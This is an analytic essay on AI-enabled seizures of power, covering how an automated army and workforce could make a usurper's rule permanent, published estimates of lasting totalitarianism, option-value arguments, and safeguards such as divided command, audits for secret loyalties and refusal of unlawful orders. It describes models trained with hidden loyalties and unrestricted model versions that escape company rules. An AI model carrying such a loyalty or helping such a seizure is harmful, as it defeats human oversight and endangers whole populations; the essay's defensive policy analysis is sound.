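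The LessWrong post *the easiest pathway to control is through executive power* gives a likely order of events for a seizure of power by a sitting head of state. He begins with steps that are legal or nearly so and easy to justify during a frightening period of rapid AI progress. Each step is ambiguous enough that officials, judges and legislators find it safest to do nothing. At this stage voters can still stop him. In Poland, the Law and Justice party spent eight years weakening the courts and turning public television into a party mouthpiece, but it lost its majority in the 2023 election and left office.

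The next stage begins when he ignores a court or cancels an election. His opponents now know what he is doing, and he still depends on people to arrest them. Officers can stall, as they did in Seoul, and workers can strike, as they did against Kapp. Once he has automated his soldiers and police, officers can no longer protect anybody by refusing an order. Strikes can still hurt him until he has also automated the power stations, farms and factories. After that, only foreign states, a fault in the machines, his own death or a change of heart could remove him or alter his course. If he goes on to dominate other countries, foreign states could no longer do so.

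These stages can overlap, and people living through them may not know which one they are in. According to the post, the visible and clearly illegal steps may come only after the point of no return. A leader can also reach a point where he no longer dares to leave office, because a successor might use his new powers against him. He then has a reason to hurry through the remaining stages.

The regime's chance of lasting depends heavily on how long the changeover takes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a usurper starts with a typical military regime's 13% annual risk, and that his risk falls steadily to 0.5% as machines take over. He has an 82% chance of getting through the changeover if it takes three years, 51% if it takes ten, and 26% if it takes twenty. The chance that the regime lasts a century is 50% with a three-year changeover, 32% with a ten-year one, and 17% with a twenty-year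 one. Even if the finished regime were perfectly secure, a usurper who needed twenty years would still have only about a one in four chance of completing the changeover.

The 13% figure may be wrong for a rich democracy, where soldiers and officials are more likely to resist at first. No such country has had a usurper with an automated army, and the LessWrong post warns that even ordinary coups provide few independent cases.

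Faster change would not necessarily favour the ruler. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that AI could speed up the social and technological changes that cause wars and shifts of power, so a single year might bring far more turmoil than people are used to. If events moved ten times faster, a 5% annual risk would become about 39%. If his factories also built robots ten times faster, his chances of completing the changeover would be the same as before. He gains only if automation speeds up more than his opponents' plotting does. AI can speed up planning before it speeds up building, so for a time it might help his opponents more, provided they still have access to it.

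The speed of the institutions opposing him also matters. According to the LessWrong post, elections, lawsuits and legislation take months or years, and a president can sometimes act before any of them takes effect. South Korea's Assembly took about two and a half hours to cancel martial law, and a court case begun that night would have come far too late to help the legislators. According to the post, opponents could also use AI to monitor the executive and coordinate faster, which might speed up some of the slower checks.

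The ruler's position at the outset may matter most. A colonel who seizes the capital has to automate the country while everyone knows he took power illegally. A president can let the army buy robots for years with the legislature's approval, so he spends most of his vulnerable period as the lawful head of government. He could lose an election during that time, but few people would have a reason to kill him. If he refuses to leave office once the robots are in place, most of the period in which people could have undone his seizure will already have passed.

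A usurper with the AI of October 2026 would have depended on human soldiers and workers for the foreseeable future, so a first success would very probably have been reversible, though reversing it might have done terrible harm. The premises would make a first success final only if the usurper took power when most of the changeover was done or got through it quickly, and in either case then found a way to remove the foreign risk. Without that last step, his own people might be unable to remove him for generations, but other countries still could.

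### What the published estimates count

A few writers have put numbers on the danger of lasting tyranny, and these numbers can look like direct answers to whether a seizure would be final. In the first version of his profile for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare multiplied three guesses:

- a 10% chance that someone invents an AI system that gives its owner a decisive edge over rivals
- a 3% chance that a totalitarian state invents it first, or that the state which does so becomes totalitarian
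- a 1% chance that this state can use AI to entrench its rule forever

The product is 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000. One reader thought this was far too low and asked why the regime had to start with a decisive edge, whether it could start as a democracy or even a company, and what justified the 1%.

The revised profile from 80,000 Hours gives a 25% chance that technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone will try it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Together these give a 0.3% chance, or about 1 in 330, over roughly the next century. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) puts the chance at "much less than 1%". The revised profile's figure is about a hundred times the original profile's. Part of the difference comes from redefining the factors, but a change this large suggests that none of them rests on much evidence.

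The 25% chance that anyone will try seems too low. The profile itself describes Chinese emperors taking immortality elixirs and Kim Il Sung receiving blood transfusions from young Koreans, and by its count about half of the world's countries are autocracies. If a technology could make a ruler permanent, some ruler would very likely try to use it within a century. Raising that factor from 25% to 90% gives about 1.1%.

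The calculation also seems to leave out a regime that entrenches itself in one large country, using technology that it may have bought or stolen. The profile suggests that controlling a powerful country in this way may be the most likely route for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, but the 5% covers only rulers who gain a decisive advantage over their rivals. In his reply to Clare, David Althaus counted regimes that permanently control a significant part of humanity's future, and thought the chance might be above 1%.

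Caplan's 5%, by contrast, is the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. If the danger were spread evenly over the first thousand years, it would be about 0.5% a century, which is close to Clare's revised figure. This makes it easier to understand why Caplan wrote in Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility, and that anyone whom his chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously.

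An earlier 80,000 Hours profile called Caplan's 5% estimate much too high because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. But his estimate only requires a regime to last a thousand years, and a regime with a 0.07% annual risk of ending would have an even chance of lasting that long without being perpetual.

Caplan's figures are more open to criticism because they don't quite agree with what he writes. He puts the risk at 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and at 0.1% if it doesn't fall. His overall figure of 5% is possible only if the chance of the world becoming one country is no more than 20%. Yet he also writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. These claims are consistent only if he expects such a government to leave its members nominally independent, as the European Union does.

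Caplan also largely excludes the kind of seizure that worries Davidson. Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, suggested in a 2006 article that a country might use a breakthrough in something like AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan answers that modern communications make it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly for long enough. AI companies' small leads over one another in 2026 support him so far, though automated research could make even a short lead valuable.

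Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, leaving aside an encounter with aliens. They say the arguments fairly robustly support a chance of at least 20%. They estimate only whether such a society is possible and give no probability that anyone will build one.

None of these figures is the chance that a successful AI-enabled seizure would be final. The closest is the 5% in Clare's revised calculation, the chance that a ruler who tries to entrench himself succeeds. That figure has to account for every way an attempt could fail, including a failure to take control of a state. If only one attempt in five took control of a state, 5% overall would mean that a quarter of those seizures became permanent. If only one in ten did, half of them would. Someone could therefore accept Clare's low estimate of stable totalitarianism and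 still think that a successful seizure would quite probably be final.

Similarly, Caplan's 25% is the chance that a single world government would become totalitarian and then last a thousand years. His figure therefore implies that a world government that did become totalitarian would have at least a one in four chance of lasting that long.

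## Does finality justify safeguards in advance, and which ones?

Even if a successful seizure would quite probably be final, it doesn't follow that a country should accept any sacrifice to prevent one. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. To argue that a seizure must be prevented in advance because it could not be undone, one has to know how much permanence adds to a loss. Economists worked on this question in the 1970s while studying whether to build on wild land.

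### The value of keeping options open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the central result in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with the example of a forest that a government can either keep or clear for farming.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the farmland would earn 20 now and 100 later. The forest earns nothing now and will later turn out to be worth either 180, perhaps because its plants contain a valuable drug, or 10, with equal probability. Clearing the forest now brings 120, while keeping it for good brings 95 on average, so clearing is better if these are the only two options. But the government could also keep the forest for now and decide once it knows what the forest is worth. Half the time it would keep the forest and get 180, and otherwise it would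 clear the land and get 100. The average is 140, which is 20 more than clearing at once. This gain is the quasi-option value.

The gain from waiting depends on the government learning more. If it would learn nothing, waiting could bring at most 100, and it should clear the forest today.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let B(0, θ) be the later benefit if the land is still wild, B(1, θ) the later benefit if somebody has developed it, and θ whatever nobody yet knows. The value of being free to decide later is

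E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

where E means the average over all the possibilities. The left-hand part is what a person gets by learning and then choosing. The right-hand part is what she gets by choosing on the averages. In the forest the difference is 140 minus 100, or 40, and the government gives up 20 of farm income to obtain it. The difference can never be negative, because someone who has learned more can still make the choice she would have made anyway. The result doesn't require anyone to dislike risk.

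Over the next decade, people will learn much more about which audits work and how far AI systems obey the law. That knowledge is useful only while courts, legislatures and companies can still act on it, and nobody could do so after a final seizure of power.

A government can preserve a forest by doing nothing, but it has to act to reduce the danger of a seizure of power. Keeping options open therefore means adopting a safeguard now and dropping it later if it proves unnecessary. Sunstein calls this "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn". He compares the cost of acting to the price of a financial option, which buys the right to decide later.

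### How long would a seizure have to last?

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit a year and cuts that year's chance of a seizure from 2% to 0.5%, and each year of the usurper's rule does 20 units of damage. If he lasts one year, the safeguard prevents an expected 0.3 units of damage (1.5% of 20), so it isn't worth buying. If he lasts ten years, it prevents 3 units. It breaks even if he lasts three and a third years.

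The safeguard can pass this test even if the seizure is neither permanent nor unusually hard to reverse. The Greek and Argentine juntas each lasted between seven and eight years, which would have been long enough. The safeguard fails only if the regime's annual risk of removal is above 30%, more than twice that of a typical military regime.

| Annual removal risk | Average duration | Saving, counting all years equally | Saving, discounting later years at 3% |
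|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 years | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 13% | 7.7 years | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 50 years | 15 | 6 |
| Zero | Forever | Unlimited | 10 |

In the last column, later losses count for less, as is usual in economics. On that basis a regime that lasts forever is less than twice as bad as one that lasts fifty years on average. Permanence hardly changes the decision, because the safeguard's benefits are several times its cost even without it. Toby Ord and other philosophers think it wrong to care less about people merely because they will live later, so they give permanence enormous weight.

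An unlimited loss, though, would justify any safeguard, however burdensome and however tiny the chance of a seizure, including safeguards that gave somebody dangerous powers. Anyone who bases the case for safeguards on a regime lasting ten or fifty years can still reject some of them as too burdensome.

The units are arbitrary, but they can be given plausible values. If 1 stands for 1% of a year's national income, a year's protection in the United States would cost about $300 billion, far more than anyone would spend on auditing AI models. Slowing down armies and research would be a larger burden than the audits. The 20 matches a 2019 estimate by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20% in the long run. Losing democracy might not reduce income by the same amount, and the loss would take years to build up.

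Money also leaves out most of what people fear. Sunstein describes a second idea of irreversible harm, in which a loss is different in kind from anything people could buy instead. He has extinct species in mind, but the idea fits the people a regime kills at least as well. It doesn't make their lives infinitely valuable for policy purposes, but it does mean that the 20 in this example stands for things a richer country couldn't buy back later.

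### Reasons to wait

The probabilities in the example are guesses. Nobody knows whether the annual chance of a seizure is 2% or a hundredth of that, and the effect of a safeguard is at least as uncertain. Forethought admits to "significant uncertainty about which specific rules would be most effective". But a decision may not need exact figures. If a seizure would last ten years, a safeguard costing 1 is worth adopting when it cuts the chance by more than half a percentage point. If a seizure would last fifty years, the safeguard has to cut the chance by only a tenth of a point. Someone who thinks the total chance is smaller than that should reject the safeguard, though perhaps not one that costs a hundredth as much. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to begin with the cheapest safeguards rather than do nothing, since doing nothing also relies on a guess about the danger.

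Waiting for a failed attempt before adopting safeguards is risky because the first attempt may succeed. About half of the coup attempts since 1950 failed, and a country that survives one can tighten its rules. In July 2025, South Korea's National Assembly amended the martial law act to bar soldiers and police from entering its building without the speaker's consent. But if half of AI-enabled attempts failed, the first would still have an even chance of succeeding. If AI raised the success rate to 80%, only one in five countries facing an attempt would get a warning.

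Plotters also learn from failed attempts. Hitler tried to take power by force in Munich in 1923, spent about nine months in prison, and decided to pursue power through elections. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, left prison two years later when the president dropped the charges, and won the presidency in 1998. Some AI-enabled attempts might also fail unnoticed. If an executive tried to train a secret loyalty into a model and the training didn't work, he could keep quiet and try again with the next model.

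A more serious difficulty is that a safeguard may itself be hard to undo. Environmental economists study the same problem with expensive power plants and rules that are politically hard to repeal. Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, observe that irreversible damage favours stronger or earlier action, while irreversible policy favours weaker or later action. The economist Sims writes that the effect of irreversible policy is often larger.

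The same can happen with seizures of power. Suppose the chance of a seizure is equally likely to be 4% a year or zero, which averages to 2%, and everyone will learn next year which it is. The safeguard cuts any danger by three quarters and costs 1 a year for ten years. A seizure would last ten years and so cost 200.

If the country can drop the safeguard at any time, it should start now, because the first year's protection is worth 3 and costs 1. If it can't, it should wait a year. Starting now carries a 50% chance of paying for nine useless years, an average waste of 4.5. Waiting avoids that waste and the first year's cost, 5.5 in all, and gives up protection worth only 3.

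If a seizure would instead last fifty years, the first year's protection is worth 15, and the country should start at once even if it can never undo the safeguard. Starting at once becomes the better choice when a seizure would last more than about eighteen years. A tyranny must therefore last longer to justify a safeguard that nobody can undo than one that people can drop, but it need not be permanent. The calculation also assumes that one year is enough to settle the question. If learning takes ten years, waiting looks much worse.

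Finally, a would-be ruler may remove a safeguard before he makes his attempt. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside American government departments, without giving Congress the thirty days' notice the law required. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The dismissals did not involve AI, but they show how quickly a president can remove overseers who depend on him for their jobs.

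In the worked example, a ruler who removed the safeguard two times out of three would reduce its effect to half a percentage point, and a seizure would have to last ten years for the safeguard to break even. The objection therefore weakens the case without defeating it. Forethought replies, in part, that other powerful people would resist the removal. Legislators and company boards lose influence when a president abolishes reporting rules or shared decisions, so they have their own reasons to defend them. Forethought also argues that a ruler has less of an excuse to scrap a safeguard that reduces productivity only slightly. Hardly anybody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have an interest in making a seizure hard for everyone.

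That last argument is more persuasive before anyone has a clear lead, because an executive whose company is a year ahead of its rivals can see that it might be the one to benefit.

The objections about removal and reversibility also conflict. A rule that a usurper can't easily remove is probably hard for the public to drop too. A partial solution is to require many people to agree before anyone can undo the rule, as with a law that two thirds of a legislature can repeal but a president cannot suspend.

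### Matching safeguards to the routes they keep open

A safeguard is most useful if it preserves a correction channel that AI would otherwise close. The main candidates differ in which channel they protect and whom they restrain.

| Safeguard | What it preserves | Would it bind a head of state? | Would it bind a company chief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided command over armed AI | Refusal by officers | Yes, if he can't choose all the officers | Only if the machines have no secret loyalty |
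| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Something like a soldier's refusal | Yes, unless he controls its training | Not if he can use a version without the rule |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Lawful control of the machines | No | Yes, if the auditors see enough |
| Several suppliers | Forces that one company can't command | No | Yes, if no supplier's machines can win alone |
| Strong AI for legislatures, courts and the press | Elections, lawsuits and exposure | Indirectly | Indirectly |

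Forethought suggests two ways to divide control over armed machines. Small groups of machines could answer to different junior officers, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. Or a large force could act together only after several people approved the order. Bigger changes to the force's objective would require more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto orders.

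If an illegal order needs the agreement of five of nine officers, each with an independent 20% chance of going along, it gets through about 2% of the time, compared with 20% for a single commander. But if the president can replace the nine with people who each have an 80% chance of agreeing, it gets through 98% of the time. Who appoints the officers therefore matters more than how many there are. The American nuclear system is a warning, because two officers must act together to launch a missile but the president alone can order the launch.

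Waiting for five signatures could lose a battle. A country could reduce that risk by requiring them only at home, where enemy missiles are less likely to be minutes away. Forethought considers a stricter rule that would bar autonomous weapons from ever firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising. Soldiers could then still refuse orders, as they did in Seoul, where their refusals saved the Assembly. The rule is also simple enough that the public could notice a breach.

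**Refusal of unlawful orders.** Machines trained to refuse unlawful orders would restore some of the protection an army loses when it replaces soldiers who could refuse. The training has to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it, which is hard when the systems of 2026 sometimes ignored plain prohibitions. Forethought recommends that several independent groups search for situations in which a model would help a coup. It also recommends that developers store and review usage records, because a plot may look harmless in any single conversation. Honest officials also lobby legislators, study power grids and draft emergency decrees.

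The law is a weak guide in some of the most important cases. The Insurrection Act gives American presidents broad power to use troops at home, so an order to send robots against a crowd might be lawful. Inserting a secret loyalty may not be a crime either, so the rules have to forbid it explicitly. Developers also have to decide in advance whose interpretation of the law counts when a president and a court disagree.

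**Audits.** According to Forethought, an auditor looking for a secret loyalty should see the training data, the code that produced it and, ideally, the history of changes to that code, as well as the finished model. Companies can help by splitting the work between teams, so that no one person controls every stage, and by taking a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as training ends. A changed fingerprint would show that somebody had altered the model later, but it would not reveal a loyalty added during training.

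Audits could also shift power from companies to governments. Hadshar told Qureshi that a well-meaning company might plant a hidden loyalty so that it could switch off its systems if a government used them to seize power. Auditors who found the loyalty would remove that check. Government oversight of AI laboratories similarly makes a coup by a company less likely but abuse by officials easier. Hidden loyalties are still too dangerous to leave to the judgement of well-meaning companies, so the remedy is probably to have auditors report to the legislature and the courts as well as to the executive.

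Buying an army's machines from several suppliers helps only if the other machines would resist a takeover, or if somebody could shut the corrupted ones down. If three companies each supply a third of the machines, and each has a 2% chance of having corrupted its share, the chance that two or more have done so is only about 0.1%. But Davidson thinks a tenth of the machines might be enough to seize power if the rest did nothing. In that case one corrupt supplier could succeed, and having three would raise the danger from 2% to about 6%. Forethought proposes an off-switch built into the hardware or simple code, so that it doesn't depend on how a neural network has learned to behave. Whoever held it would need careful watching, since a foreign enemy who stole it could disarm the country. The suppliers would also have to design their machines with different companies' AI, so that they didn't all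 share one hidden flaw.

Having more suppliers may even be harmful when the threat is a head of state. If each of three companies had an even chance of refusing an abusive contract, a leader would find at least one willing company seven times out of eight. The Pentagon quickly found one when Anthropic refused. To prevent this, a law or a shared industry rule would have to hold every supplier to the same limits.

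**Access for other institutions.** A legislature that relied on the president's AI to examine the president's plans would struggle to object to them. Forethought therefore wants people in every party and branch of government, and the public where possible, to have access to AI that is good at political and legal strategy. It wants hacking tools to go first to those who defend important systems, and military research tools to stay restricted but be supervised by several bodies. Hadshar thinks particular groups may be a more important check than the public at large, and asks how journalists and the Supreme Court will get and analyse their information in ten or twenty years.

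This safeguard is among the cheapest and is easy to reverse. A court that could analyse a complicated decree overnight would be useful even if nobody ever attempted a coup. But AI tools that help citizens coordinate will also help plotters, as Hadshar acknowledges. These institutions would need more than one source of AI, including some models that run on their own computers.

These safeguards do little about the foreign channel. For that, Forethought suggests supporting advanced AI and chip supply in several countries, or sharing decisions by treaty. Its model for such a treaty is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain each promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave up its veto in 1948, when it wanted American help and had little to bargain with. A veto over the use of advanced AI would likewise be a weak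 safeguard if the ally holding it had no advanced AI of its own.

### What was in place in late 2026

The AI companies' published rules partly provide the second safeguard in the table. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, forbids the model to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. It says Claude should refuse such requests even from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

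These rules are unusually direct, but the companies wrote them and can rewrite them. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says it has specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution. Researchers also often work with versions of a model that lack the usual refusals, to test what it can do. A chief executive who could use such a version privately would escape the rules. Forethought advises companies to log all use of these versions and require several people's permission, or to avoid making them. Few outsiders could tell in 2026 how well any company did this.

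Boards are supposed to restrain company chiefs, but their record is mixed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees used their power to protect him, but he needed them, and a chief whose research staff were mostly AI systems would not need them.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the auditor looked for secret loyalties, it could make a plot by an executive considerably harder. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Only the companies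 made commitments, so it does not restrain a president.

State law was firmer but aimed at other dangers. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and protect certain employees who report dangers. It does not require an outside audit. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers dangers such as help with biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control, but does not mention models that secretly obey their developer's chief. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The protection for employees may prove the most useful part, because a secret loyalty would be easiest to expose while people still did some of the work.

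Military contracts came closest to restraining a head of state. When OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon, it said the contract referred to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons then in force, so that a later change of policy would not loosen the limits. It also said it would keep running its own safety systems. A president can't rewrite such terms alone, but he could cancel the contract, buy elsewhere or punish the company, as had just happened to Anthropic. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons is weaker, since a defence secretary can rewrite it.

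Criminal law deters presidents less than it once did. In July 2024 the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that this would protect a president who organised a military coup to stay in office. The majority thought the dissenters' fears were exaggerated. Congress can still impeach a president, but conviction requires two thirds of the Senate, and a president with an automated army might ignore the vote.

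Congress's control of military spending is probably the stronger restraint on an American president. The Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, because the framers feared standing armies. Congress could by law refuse to pay for any armed robot without divided command, an independent off-switch and an outside audit. No president could repeal such a law alone, and a later Congress could relax it if it proved too cautious. But the two-year limit would be a much weaker check on robots than on soldiers, who need paying every month. Robots that the army already owns need only electricity and spare parts, so Congress would have most of its leverage before the first large purchase.
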